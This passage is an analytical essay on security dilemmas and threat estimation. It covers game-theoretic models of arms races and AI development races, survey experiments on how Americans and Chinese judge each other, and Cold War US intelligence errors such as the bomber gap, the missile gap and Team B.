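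In the model, each of two states is either greedy, meaning that it wants to expand, or wants only security. Neither state knows which kind the other is or how much the other fears it. Each has some private intelligence about the other, decides whether to build weapons, and may attack. Kydd assumes that striking first gives an advantage, since otherwise there would be no danger of war between two states that want only security.

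Correct reasoning can make us more suspicious of a rival, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that of 100 possible rivals, 30 are greedy and 70 want only security. Half of those 70 are afraid of us, and the other half trust us. The greedy and frightened rivals build up their forces, while the trusting ones don't. If we see our rival build up its forces, it must be one of the 30 greedy ones or the 35 frightened ones, so the chance that it is greedy rises from 30% to 46% (30/65).

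An analyst who leaves out our own forces makes the same error as in the earlier example with Bayes' rule. If the analyst counts only 7 of the 70 as frightened, the chance that the rival is greedy appears to be 81% (30/37). A rise of 16 percentage points was justified, and the omission adds another 35.

Bias can greatly speed up an arms race, but removing it wouldn't prevent every race. Two governments with excellent analysts could still frighten each other, because a frightened state and a greedy one often act the same way. So besides better assessment, a peaceful state would need some way to show that it is peaceful.

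In Kydd's model, a state can reassure its rival by not building. In the example above, a rival that doesn't build must be one of the 35 that trust us, so its restraint should make us less afraid. If we hold back too, both sides can become less suspicious. Kydd finds that weak states, and states that would suffer greatly from an arms race or a war, are especially likely to send this signal.

A reassuring signal has to carry some risk, or a greedy state would send it too. But if it is too risky, a state that wants only security can't safely send it. Words alone are a poor signal because they carry almost no risk. Kydd mentions a newspaper interview in which the German kaiser claimed that his new navy was meant for use against Japan. This did not reassure the British, and relations between Britain and Germany got worse.

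A government that ignores its own posture is likely to have trouble signaling restraint. Its leaders may think they have already shown restraint, while the rival has noticed only the programs that went ahead. They may then take the rival's failure to respond as proof of bad faith.

### Races to build advanced AI

In Richardson's equations, a country that overestimates its rival builds too many weapons. In a race to develop advanced AI, it may also be too careless. A country or company that expects to be worse off if it finishes second has a reason to skip safety tests, and its estimate of the rival's progress affects how many it skips.

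How strongly a state reacts to an estimate of its rival's progress depends largely on how bad its leaders think it would be to come second. Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. His example is the American debate over whether to rush to develop the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters answered that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". The two groups disagreed about what a Soviet lead would mean, so a better estimate of Soviet progress alone could not have settled the argument.

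Some people who want the United States to race make a similar claim about AI. They expect that the first country to build a powerful enough system will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to dominate the world. If leaders believe this, even weak evidence that a rival is close to building such a system can seem to justify rushing to build it first.

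Stafford and colleagues' model combines a security dilemma with a patent race. According to Hatz's summary, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous in this model. Investment in safety can also increase the overall risk because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner, much as better brakes may encourage a driver to go faster.

A country that underestimates its lead in an AI race may cut safety testing short. Suppose that a new AI system has a 12% chance of causing a serious accident, and that each month of testing lowers this by one percentage point. The leading country tests for as long as it thinks its lead will last. If it knows it is eight months ahead, it tests for eight months and the risk falls to 4%. If it has the same lead but relies on a worst-case estimate that the rival is only two months behind, it tests for two months and accepts a risk of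 10%, though the rival has done nothing to increase the danger.

A more accurate estimate of a rival's progress makes a race safer in some circumstances, but it can also raise the risk. Suppose the leader believes it is eight months ahead when its real lead is two. If its intelligence agency corrects the mistake, the leader will cut its testing from eight months to two, and the risk from its system will rise from 4% to 10%. The leader wasn't necessarily safer with the wrong estimate, because the rival would have overtaken it after two months, and the outcome would then have depended on how carefully the rival tested.

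Long leads may be rare. Hatz describes a study by Toby Ord of the American effort to build the atomic bomb, which Soviet spies penetrated. Ord argues that even if AI developers had security as tight as that at Los Alamos, the main laboratory, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind, leaving very little time for safety work just before the finish. If Ord is right, an estimate that puts the rival close behind will often be correct, and leaders will feel pressure to cut corners even when they haven't misjudged the gap.

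Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about which of these dangers matters more. In their collection with other researchers, Kreps argues that the main risk comes from a long period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of valuable work at least as well as people. During that period, governments would be very unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions and could easily miscalculate. She therefore thinks a faster, more open race might be more stable.

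Brundage answers that speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, which he says is already happening among companies. The calculation above partly supports both Kreps and Brundage. Uncertainty can make a leader rush for no reason, as Kreps fears, but a close race in which competitors are open with each other gives leaders an accurate reason to rush. Kreps's proposal also depends on this openness, and the collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make it less likely.

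Some arguments for racing leave out the rival's reaction. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the prospect of a decisive advantage justifies racing only if one treats the United States as "an isolated entity". Once China can respond, supporters have to show that racing is still the best choice after China launches a similar project or tries to obstruct the American one. Showing that the United States would finish ahead of China is not enough, because a country can end up in the lead and still be worse off than if it had not raced, as in the table above.

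Mateusz warns that a large American project could provoke the race that its supporters say they are responding to. The usual reply is that China would race whatever the United States did. If so, a mistaken estimate would do far less harm, because acting on it would not provoke China into racing. But this is a claim about China's intentions, and the American side would need evidence for it.

Underestimating a rival can also be dangerous, especially near the end of a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that two countries might go to war because both expect to win, which could happen if one doesn't know that the other has already broken into its computer systems. An analyst who always chose the lower estimate for fear of a spiral would make that kind of war more likely.

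## Do people judge a rival by a different standard from themselves?

In surveys, people usually judge an act more harshly when a rival country commits it than when their own does. That isn't always a mistake, because a missile is more dangerous to a country when an enemy owns it. But if the people of two countries each call their own side defensive and the other aggressive, at least one group is wrong.

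### The same acts by two countries

In 1961 the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke conversational Russian, wrote about a visit to the Soviet Union. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, quotes his remark that the Russians' distorted picture of Americans was "curiously similar to our view of them". Each side saw the other's actions as aggressive and sometimes missed their shared interests.

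In the early 1960s, Stuart Oskamp looked for this double standard more systematically by asking American university students about similar or identical acts by the United States and the Soviet Union. He reported in 1965 that they did not judge the two countries alike. Oskamp and Hartry (1968), in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, then studied the views of 320 first-year students on 50 acts that both countries had recently carried out, looking for groups of acts that students tended to rate similarly. For both countries, the main group consisted of warlike or hostile acts, but the smaller groups had little in common between the two countries. The students seem to have agreed on what was plainly hostile, while the meaning of other acts depended more on which country had done them. Building a new data centre would be one of these more ambiguous acts.

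A later replication, *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions*, reused some of Oskamp's statements with American and French-Canadian students and found a double standard in both groups. The Canadians weren't judging their own country, so national pride can't be the whole explanation. They may have been favouring an ally or may have thought the American government deserved more trust, and a questionnaire can't show whether they were wrong.

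*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports a better test, a survey experiment in both China and the United States. Respondents considered two imagined confrontations, one in the South China Sea and one around Hawaii. In both countries, people thought their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively. The double standard was stronger among the Chinese respondents, who saw American intentions far more negatively than Americans saw Chinese ones.

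### Two countries that would both rather hold back

Abbe also describes a 2012 study by Daniel Ames and colleagues, in which American adults said they would prefer the United States and China to both reduce their military activity in the South China Sea. They generally thought that Chinese citizens would prefer China to escalate on its own. If Chinese citizens also preferred that both sides reduce their activity, the two countries could end up in a contest that neither public wanted.

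A simple game shows how. Two countries each decide whether to arm or hold back, and each values the four possible outcomes as follows, with 4 the best:

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4 | 1 |
| We arm | 3 | 2 |

Each country would most like both to hold back (4), and its second choice is to arm alone (3). But each believes that its rival ranks these two outcomes the other way round. Such a rival would arm whatever the country did, because it would get 4 instead of 3 if the country held back and 2 instead of 1 if the country armed. The country therefore arms too, since 2 is better than 1. Both reason this way, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

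The psychologist Scott Plous calls this a perceptual dilemma. Correcting the two countries' beliefs about each other could change what they do, whereas in the better-known prisoner's dilemma it would change nothing, because both really would prefer to arm alone. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 3p + 1, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

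Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, argued that the nuclear arms race fitted this model better than the prisoner's dilemma, and returned to the question in *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993). The 1985 evidence came from surveys of the US Senate and of people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and from both governments' public declarations. The Soviet evidence is weak because stand-ins can't show what Soviet leaders wanted, and public declarations are a poor guide to it. Senators may also have given the answers that sounded best.

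An experiment by Plous (1987) gave firmer evidence about how people behave once they are in such a game. Volunteers played either the perceptual dilemma or the prisoner's dilemma against one of two strategies. One strategy matched what the volunteer did, while the other began with unconditional cooperation and then switched to matching. Matching alone kept the competition going in both games. Opening with cooperation won significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. We would expect this from the table above, because in the perceptual dilemma a rival that sees us hold back does best by holding back too.

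### Where the double standard comes from

Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies, found little overall sign that people attribute their own acts to circumstances and other people's to character. This tendency is the usual psychological explanation for why people judge a rival by a different standard. It would lead a country to believe that it arms out of necessity while its rival arms out of aggression.

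Psychologists have better evidence for a related habit. People, at least in Western countries, often attribute others' actions to character even when circumstances obviously matter. In research that Abbe reviews, Americans who knew a speaker was paid to argue a position still assumed the speaker believed it. East Asians do this less. When asked whether a helpful person would help again in a new situation, Koreans considered both the person and the situation, while Americans tended to ignore the situation.

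If a general habit of blaming character caused the double standard between countries, Chinese respondents should have shown a smaller double standard than Americans. They showed a larger one in the experiment by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, so the habit can't be the main cause.

A narrower explanation remains plausible, which is that people fill gaps in their knowledge with what they already believe about a particular rival. In the study by Ames and colleagues, Americans who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume that Chinese people wanted the same things they did. Americans who felt different relied more on a stereotype of Chinese people as competitive and eager to dominate. Either belief can mislead an assessor, because feeling similar encourages mirror-imaging and feeling different encourages people to see a threat whether or not there is one.

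### Does it help to take the rival's view?

Even if people misjudge a rival because they see only their own side, asking them to imagine the other side's view may not help. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek asked some American and Chinese respondents to first consider how the other country saw the situation. Americans who did so became more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but Chinese respondents became more inclined to escalate after such a step, which they saw as a sign of weakness.

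Imagining a rival's thoughts doesn't supply new facts about them. The Chinese respondents began with a more negative view of American aims, and the exercise may have made them rely on that view more. Abbe notes that the data date from 2016 and that American opinion of China has since worsened. The share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024, so Americans today might react more as the Chinese did. The direction of the effect also isn't settled. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that reanalyses survey and experimental data from both countries, reports that taking the other side's view reduced support for escalation.

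Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about factors theorists expect to ease the security dilemma, such as trade, nuclear weapons and the difference between offensive and defensive arms. They also told people that the dilemma works in both directions, which comes close to asking them to look at their own country from outside. None of these prompts easily reduced the threat people perceived. A survey prompt is a weaker treatment, though, than a year spent reading a rival's documents.

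The effect of taking another's perspective also depends on the setting. Abbe describes an experiment in the Chinese province of Zhejiang in which students decided how much money to send to a partner. Taking the partner's perspective led them to send more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. But in a Canadian simulation of an arms race, where players negotiated face to face, pairs who both took the other's perspective did better together and reached more peaceful outcomes, while pairs who felt more sympathy for each other reached fewer. Understanding an opponent evidently differs from sympathizing with one, and understanding seems more useful when both sides have it and can talk.

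People may also sincerely try to understand a rival's fear and still get it wrong. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) tested this with 839 Americans and two domestic issues, climate change and illegal immigration. Half rated how much their issue threatened nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. The other half guessed how people concerned about the issue would answer. Landau-Wells compared these guesses with the range of real answers and with 500 sets of random answers.

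People who thought the issue was dangerous guessed better than chance. Those who didn't landed within the range of real answers less often than random guesses would, although their misses were closer than random ones. They seem to have been trying, but with the wrong picture of the people they were thinking about. Sharing a belief about the danger mattered more than sharing a party or an ideology, and thinking first about the other people's emotions didn't significantly help.

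An official who sees nothing threatening in their own country's AI program is in a similar position to those sceptics. If told to imagine how the program looks from abroad, that official may give a confident but mistaken answer. Landau-Wells's subjects had no enemy and nobody trying to deceive them, so the task is probably harder for governments. Abbe recommends "perspective seeking", which means looking for evidence of what a rival thinks and testing one's assumptions against it.

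### Does calling AI a race change minds?

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, ran an early experiment on how Americans respond to talk of an AI arms race. They randomly assigned some respondents to read one of three short news articles:

- A national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
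- Stephen Hawking appealed for AI that would serve all people, in an article with the same warning about war.

Only the Musk article had a clear effect, a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The official's call to stay ahead of China had little effect. But everyone in the experiment, including those who read no article, had already read that "an AI arms race is beginning". The experiment therefore couldn't measure the effect of race framing, and the official's article may have had little to add.

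Respondents also didn't see racing and cooperating as opposites. Their answers on military investment and on working with China were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Each respondent was asked to rate only one country's AI research, and 46% rated American research above average or best in the world, while 52% said the same of Chinese research. So the public in 2019 didn't need a worst-case estimate to believe that China was at least equal to the United States in AI research.

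More recent polls show larger shifts. In a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, Gallup found that 39% of Americans supported developing autonomous AI weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% if other nations developed them first. Axios headlined its 2025 story *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, although Gallup describes the question as being about other nations in general.

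Many of these Americans would build weapons only because someone else had. The shift alone doesn't show a double standard, but they would be applying one if they saw the same decision in Beijing as proof of aggression.

A poll by America's New Majority Project, a campaign group, also recorded a 14-point rise, with the share who wanted the fastest possible development growing to 33% after people had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Half still wanted limits. Neither poll is as good as a randomised experiment, because people who hear a question again with a new fact attached may guess that the pollster expects a different answer.

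In a survey of 2,702 registered voters, most preferred stricter AI regulation even if China might take the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). People seem more willing to match a rival's weapons than to give up safety rules for the sake of a lead. But the question presented losing the lead only as a possibility, and voters might answer differently after a Chinese breakthrough.

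Other studies suggest that worry about Chinese AI mostly reflects worry about China itself. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 Americans rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership was more important, but were no more or less worried about China leading.

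Two experiments varied the nationality of a technology. Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, ran a pilot in which 199 Americans rated how far the government should encourage or restrict the use of a technology. An advanced technology scored 3.5 if it was American and 2.6 if it belonged to a competitor. A competitor's less advanced technology scored 2.9, so respondents seemed less willing to encourage a competitor's technology when it was more advanced. With so few respondents, that difference of 0.3 could easily be chance, but the 0.9 gap between the American and the competitor's advanced technology is less likely to be.

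Cheng (2026) described an experiment that attributed the same AI model to the respondents' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. In another experiment, signals of a technological threat significantly lowered positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. Cheng concludes that people judge AI partly by the country it represents. Some distrust of a foreign model is sensible, since it may carry risks that a performance test wouldn't reveal. An analyst who shares this distrust still has to keep it out of an estimate of how good the model is.

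### Officials and analysts

Findings from students and survey respondents may also apply to the officials who write threat assessments. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) compares 162 pairs of results from experiments on political elites and the general public. The differences in how the two groups made decisions were smaller than political scientists had assumed. Many of the differences in their attitudes came from the kinds of people in each group, not from the elites' expertise.

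Working in groups doesn't seem to remove the problem. In three large experiments from 2022, Kertzer and other researchers studied biases that tend to make people more hawkish, such as discounting a proposal because an adversary made it. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and diverse groups did no better. In a 2025 experiment, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less when new information arrived. These findings are especially worrying for National Intelligence Estimates, because agencies have to agree on the wording.

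Officials in powerful countries may also be biased toward seeing threats. *The Damocles Delusion* argues that a sense of national power has this effect because it makes people rely more on gut feeling and existing beliefs. Its evidence includes experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites, and the language of American officials during the Cold War. If this is right, a government that pulls ahead in AI won't necessarily feel safer.

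Foreign-policy specialists can misjudge even their own country's public. Kertzer and colleagues (2026) compared surveys of 4,852 American specialists and 13,687 members of the public from 2004 to 2024. The specialists thought the public was more isolationist than it was, mostly because they relied on stereotypes. They could have checked their impression against an opinion poll, but no such check is available for the private views of a foreign leadership.

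None of these experiments studied intelligence analysts making a real estimate. Analysts have secret sources, colleagues who criticise their drafts and often months to write. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer compared quick and careful thinking using a time-pressure experiment, a survey and Cold War records. Intuition favoured standing firm and retaliating, as the deterrence model recommends, while careful thought favoured diplomacy. An analyst with months to think may therefore be less quick to see aggression than a leader who reads the estimate during a crisis. But if the rival really is aggressive, the leader's quick suspicion would be the better guide.

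## What did Cold War intelligence estimates get wrong?

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies usually overestimated how large Soviet forces would become, but in the 1960s they greatly underestimated it. The US government has since declassified many of the forecasts, so historians can compare them with what the Soviet Union built. Satellite photographs corrected some of the errors within months. Others lasted for years because analysts who could count Soviet weapons accurately still misjudged how Soviet leaders saw American forces.

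### The bomber gap

At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American air attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new Soviet jet bomber that seemed able to reach the United States. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice that many. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of these estimates, the same ten aircraft had apparently flown past the stand more than once in different formations. Fred Kaplan, a journalist whose account Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, treats this as an unconfirmed theory.

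The agencies soon forecast a Soviet fleet of 700 to 800 heavy bombers. Garthoff reports that the Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 that it used as tankers to refuel other aircraft.

Analysts had little evidence about Soviet plans, so they estimated what Soviet leaders would need. In a March 1956 estimate that the CIA history reprints, they admitted relying partly on "judgments of how Soviet leaders may assess their future requirements". They assumed Soviet leaders would think it essential to be able to destroy American nuclear forces. By Kaplan's account, American targeting studies had found that this would take about 500 bombers, and analysts readily believed evidence that pointed to such a number.

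The estimate included American forces only as a list of targets. Had it also included them as a possible reason for Soviet leaders to feel threatened, it would have suggested different Soviet needs, such as more air defences.

A group of CIA economists found a flaw in the forecast by studying the numbers on the bombers' tails. The Air Force believed that the Moscow factory built Bisons in batches of ten. The economists saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The dates of manufacture also left too little time to build the missing planes. The economists concluded that the factory built Bisons in batches of five, so production was about half what the Air Force thought.

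The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. The objection was reasonable, but the Air Force also had money at stake, because a large Soviet bomber fleet would justify a large American one. Army intelligence, whose service competed for the same budget, sided with the CIA.

In the summer of 1956, photographs from the U-2 spy plane disproved an Air Force claim that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bison bombers, according to a CIA text in the C&E Museum's *Metz, France*. Forecasts of Soviet bomber strength still fell slowly. In May 1957, the CIA memorandum *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* estimated that Soviet units had 65 to 85 heavy bombers of two types. The previous year's estimate had predicted 220 by mid-1957. Officials agreed that this shortfall cast doubt on their forecast of about 800 by mid-1960, but they preferred to wait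 for more evidence and revise all the military forecasts together.

John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House aide, later compared the next two annual estimates in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. He noted that the forecast for 1960 had dropped from 400–600 heavy bombers and tankers to 100–200.

### The missile gap

American analysts raised their forecast for Soviet missiles as they lowered the one for bombers. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Analysts had expected the first operational Soviet missiles in 1960 or 1961. After the launches, they moved the expected date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA briefing note *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*. The new evidence made their forecast less accurate, since Garthoff considers the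 original dates close to what happened.

Later accounts disagree about how many missiles the agencies expected, and when. Garthoff writes that a December 1957 estimate predicted up to 500 by mid-1961. Kaplan attributes the figure of 500 to a November estimate, which he says predicted it for the end of 1962, or a year earlier in a crash program. The December estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), allows for 500 missiles two or at most three years after the first ten, or some time between mid-1960 and mid-1962. The Soviet Union had four of these missiles in mid-1961.

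The program of 500 missiles in the December estimate was "selected arbitrarily" to test whether the Soviet economy could support one of that size. The estimate concluded that it could, at a cost of between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion, but also stated that there was no evidence of a Soviet plan to build such a force. That warning was in the discussion and not in the conclusions, which the agencies also circulated separately. A reader of the conclusions alone would have learned only that 500 was an arbitrary definition of a substantial force and that the Soviet Union could probably have one soon.

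By February 1960 the agencies were making a forecast for each year. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, in a CIA history that Bird and Bird also reprint, set it beside the number of launchers that the Soviet Union turned out to have:

| Middle of | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
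| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The estimators did consider American plans in this forecast. They assumed that the United States would complete its approved programs and that Soviet planners could learn enough about those programs from public sources (CIA, 1960). They calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would give the Soviet Union a very high assurance of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. They expected a "steep increase" in what the Soviet Union would need once the United States began to protect its sites (State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate*).

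Estimators did expect the Soviet Union to respond to American weapons, but as an attacker would, which qualifies Garthoff's finding that they almost never considered Soviet reactions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs three missiles for each of 50 American bases, or 150 in all. If the United States adds 50 protected sites that take six missiles each, the attacker needs 450, although nothing has changed in the Soviet Union. A government that mainly feared an American attack would instead calculate how many of its own missiles would survive one.

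Service interests widened the disagreement. In August 1960, by Parkinson and Potter's account, the Army and Navy favoured a forecast of 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700. Garthoff gives 700 as the upper figure of the estimate itself. The services and the CIA all worked from the same few test flights and rough guesses about factory capacity. Bird and Bird point out that the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit from exaggeration, exaggerated the most. The Army and Navy were closest to the truth, but they also had an interest in a low figure because they competed with the Air Force for money.

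Some of the pressure for higher estimates came from industry. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Convair could expect more orders if the Soviet program looked larger, and Symington was preparing to run for president. The CIA had counted six tests and stood by that figure.

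Analysts also drew opposite conclusions from a lack of evidence. When Soviet tests almost stopped in 1958 and 1959, the Air Force concluded that the missile worked and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly thought that engineers had run into problems. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. The Air Force answered that the agencies were missing the others. In another estimate that year, which appears in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, analysts acknowledged that they had identified no operational site beyond the test range, but they still inferred mass production from the time since testing began and the success of the tests.

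Analysts had good reason to doubt the forecast once they looked at the American program. Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow of the CIA asked American contractors what it took to build missile bases. They calculated that a force of 500 missiles on the forecast schedule could require as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of a workforce anywhere near that size.

Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that the evidence on missile production and deployment was so poor that "we would prefer to pass over it completely". But the missiles seemed too dangerous to leave out, so the agencies gave numbers. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) includes both Kent's note and a 1968 review that Howard Stoertz wrote for the agency. Stoertz acknowledged that the estimates had "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects, but pointed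 out that the agencies had not compared Soviet forces with American ones. Politicians and officials had made that comparison in public.

Critics who publicly compared the two countries' missile forces used a different standard for each. According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, they compared the number of missiles the United States had scheduled with estimates of how many the Soviet Union would have. Kaplan gives the American schedule as 24 missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961.

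### What the satellites showed

To rule out a large Soviet missile force, the agencies needed pictures of every area where one might be. The U-2 could not provide them, because it photographed only narrow strips of a huge country. President Eisenhower also stopped the flights for sixteen months, partly because of Soviet protests, and the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960.

The first successful CORONA spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Premier Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing about the missile program. That June the CIA still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 missile launchers, and the Air Force estimated 120 or more. By September the agencies had used new photographs to lower the estimate to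 between 10 and 25.

The Soviet Union decided to wait for a better missile because its first one was huge and could not be kept fueled for long. Khrushchev hid this weakness by boasting of mass production, and in June 1959 CIA analysts accepted the boast as fact. A rival can therefore deliberately lead others to overestimate its strength, and may face a larger opposing force as a result.

Bird and Bird judge that the United States was ahead by 1961, and probably as early as 1959. It had begun or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs after the Soviet successes of 1957. Garthoff cautions that it is hard to tell how much the estimates affected American programs, since a frightened public and Congress had seen Sputnik for themselves.

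### Expecting too few missiles

After 1961 the agencies usually knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but for several years they expected it to stop building them sooner than it did. The table shows their forecasts for intercontinental missiles as Garthoff reports them. The 1972 outcome comes from an estimate posted by The Black Vault, a document archive.

| Year of estimate | Forecast | Outcome |
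|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |
| 1967 | 1,000–1,300 by 1972 | 1,527 |

The 1964 forecast was wrong by at least 671 missiles, a larger error than the one for mid-1961 that had caused such alarm. A 1972 arms control agreement froze the number of Soviet launchers, and without it the later forecasts might have been even further off.

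The estimators erred because they misjudged Soviet aims, not because their photographs were poor. They thought the Soviet Union wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent", which a few hundred protected missiles could provide. In 1964 they agreed, without dissent, that the Soviet Union would not try to match the total American force.

Garthoff objects that the United States had itself built more than 1,000 missiles for deterrence. It wanted enough missiles to survive a first strike, and Soviet leaders could be expected to want the same. They might also want to match the American total as a sign of equal standing. The estimators knew exactly how large the American force was, but failed to use it as evidence of what a country seeking deterrence might build.

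Considering how each side would react to the other did not guarantee a better forecast. In 1966 the estimators assumed that the Soviet Union would limit its build-up to avoid provoking a larger American one, and this assumption helped to keep their forecast too low.

The Air Force, which had been furthest from the truth in 1961, was now closer to it. It forecast that the Soviet Union would have 600 to 900 missiles in 1970, and in 1966 it argued that the Soviets wanted at least as many as the United States. The other agencies reached a similar view in 1969. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter later used such underestimates to dispute the idea that exaggerated fears drove the arms race.

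Analysts also underestimated how many shorter-range weapons the Soviet Union would aim at Europe and Asia. In 1960 they thought it would need 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it eventually deployed 709. They had expected its medium bombers to level off at about 700 in 1958, but by 1960 it had more than twice that many.

In 1963 American intelligence estimators admitted "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" for forces aimed at the regions around the Soviet Union, which they called "peripheral", and suggested that Soviet strategic thinking was behind the times. Garthoff answers that Soviet leaders saw these regions as far from peripheral, because American and NATO nuclear forces were stationed there. The estimators had mirror-imaged by assuming that Soviet planners shared the American concern with weapons that could cross an ocean.

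The same mistake made Soviet air defences hard to understand. American analysts compared them with the bombers of the US Strategic Air Command and wondered why the Soviet Union spent so much on defences that would not stop them. But the Soviet Union also had to consider other American aircraft and the air forces of its neighbours. Some analysts could not see the point of the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile, and wrongly concluded that it was meant to shoot down ballistic missiles.

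Analysts could have corrected these errors by mapping the American and allied forces that could strike the Soviet Union and asking what Soviet generals would want in response. More photographs would not have corrected them.

### Team B

American officials had missed the Soviet build-up of the late 1960s, and they became more worried about its purpose. Some members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the estimates had become complacent. They proposed that a group of sceptics write a rival estimate from the same secret evidence. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

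Team B thought the official estimators assumed that Soviet leaders shared American ideas about nuclear war. It believed those leaders had not accepted that each side should remain able to destroy the other, and that equality and stability played no noticeable part in their military thinking. In Team B's view, they hoped to defeat capitalism by other means but were preparing for a third world war as if it were unavoidable. Team B warned that within ten years they might expect to have enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. Its members also suspected that CIA civilians had softened the military services' warnings because of bureaucratic rivalry.

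The charge of mirror-imaging had some basis, since the agencies had indeed underestimated Soviet missiles by assuming that the Soviet Union would be content with a modest deterrent. But Team B's own specific predictions turned out badly. Garthoff, who had once worked on estimates at the CIA, finds that virtually all its criticisms of the official estimate were wrong:

- It expected 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, and there were 235.
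- It expected a mobile system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Soviet Union never fielded.
- It thought the civilian economy would not restrain the Soviet military, but Soviet leaders had just slowed their military spending.

Team B repeated an error from the missile gap when it treated missing evidence as a bad sign. The agencies had found no new Soviet method of detecting submarines without using sound, and Team B considered this ominous. If analysts count both finding something and finding nothing as signs of danger, no evidence can reassure them.

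Stephen Rosen of Harvard University defends the exercise, although he accepts that some projections were wrong. He thinks it forced analysts to confront the possibility that Soviet leaders saw nuclear superiority as worth a great deal of money. Richard Betts of Columbia University regrets that it ended without a full debate between the two groups. A debate could have made each group defend its assumptions, but both had studied mainly the Soviet side.

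From 1974 to 1986, official US estimates exaggerated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. From 1978 to 1985, even the lowest forecasts of Soviet warheads exceeded the number deployed. After the United States failed to ratify the SALT II arms treaty of 1979, estimators assumed that the treaty's limits would no longer apply and raised their forecasts further, but the Soviet Union built much less than they expected.

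### An "unprecedented" build-up

The Soviet Union added 1,050 missile launchers and bombers to its long-range nuclear forces from 1968 to 1972. Team B and others called such growth "unprecedented", although the United States had added 1,060 from 1963 to 1967. Garthoff's comparison shows that the Soviet pace was not unusual. But the Soviet Union, which had started much further behind, had also added several hundred missiles in the earlier period, so the comparison doesn't show that the two build-ups were equal over the whole decade.

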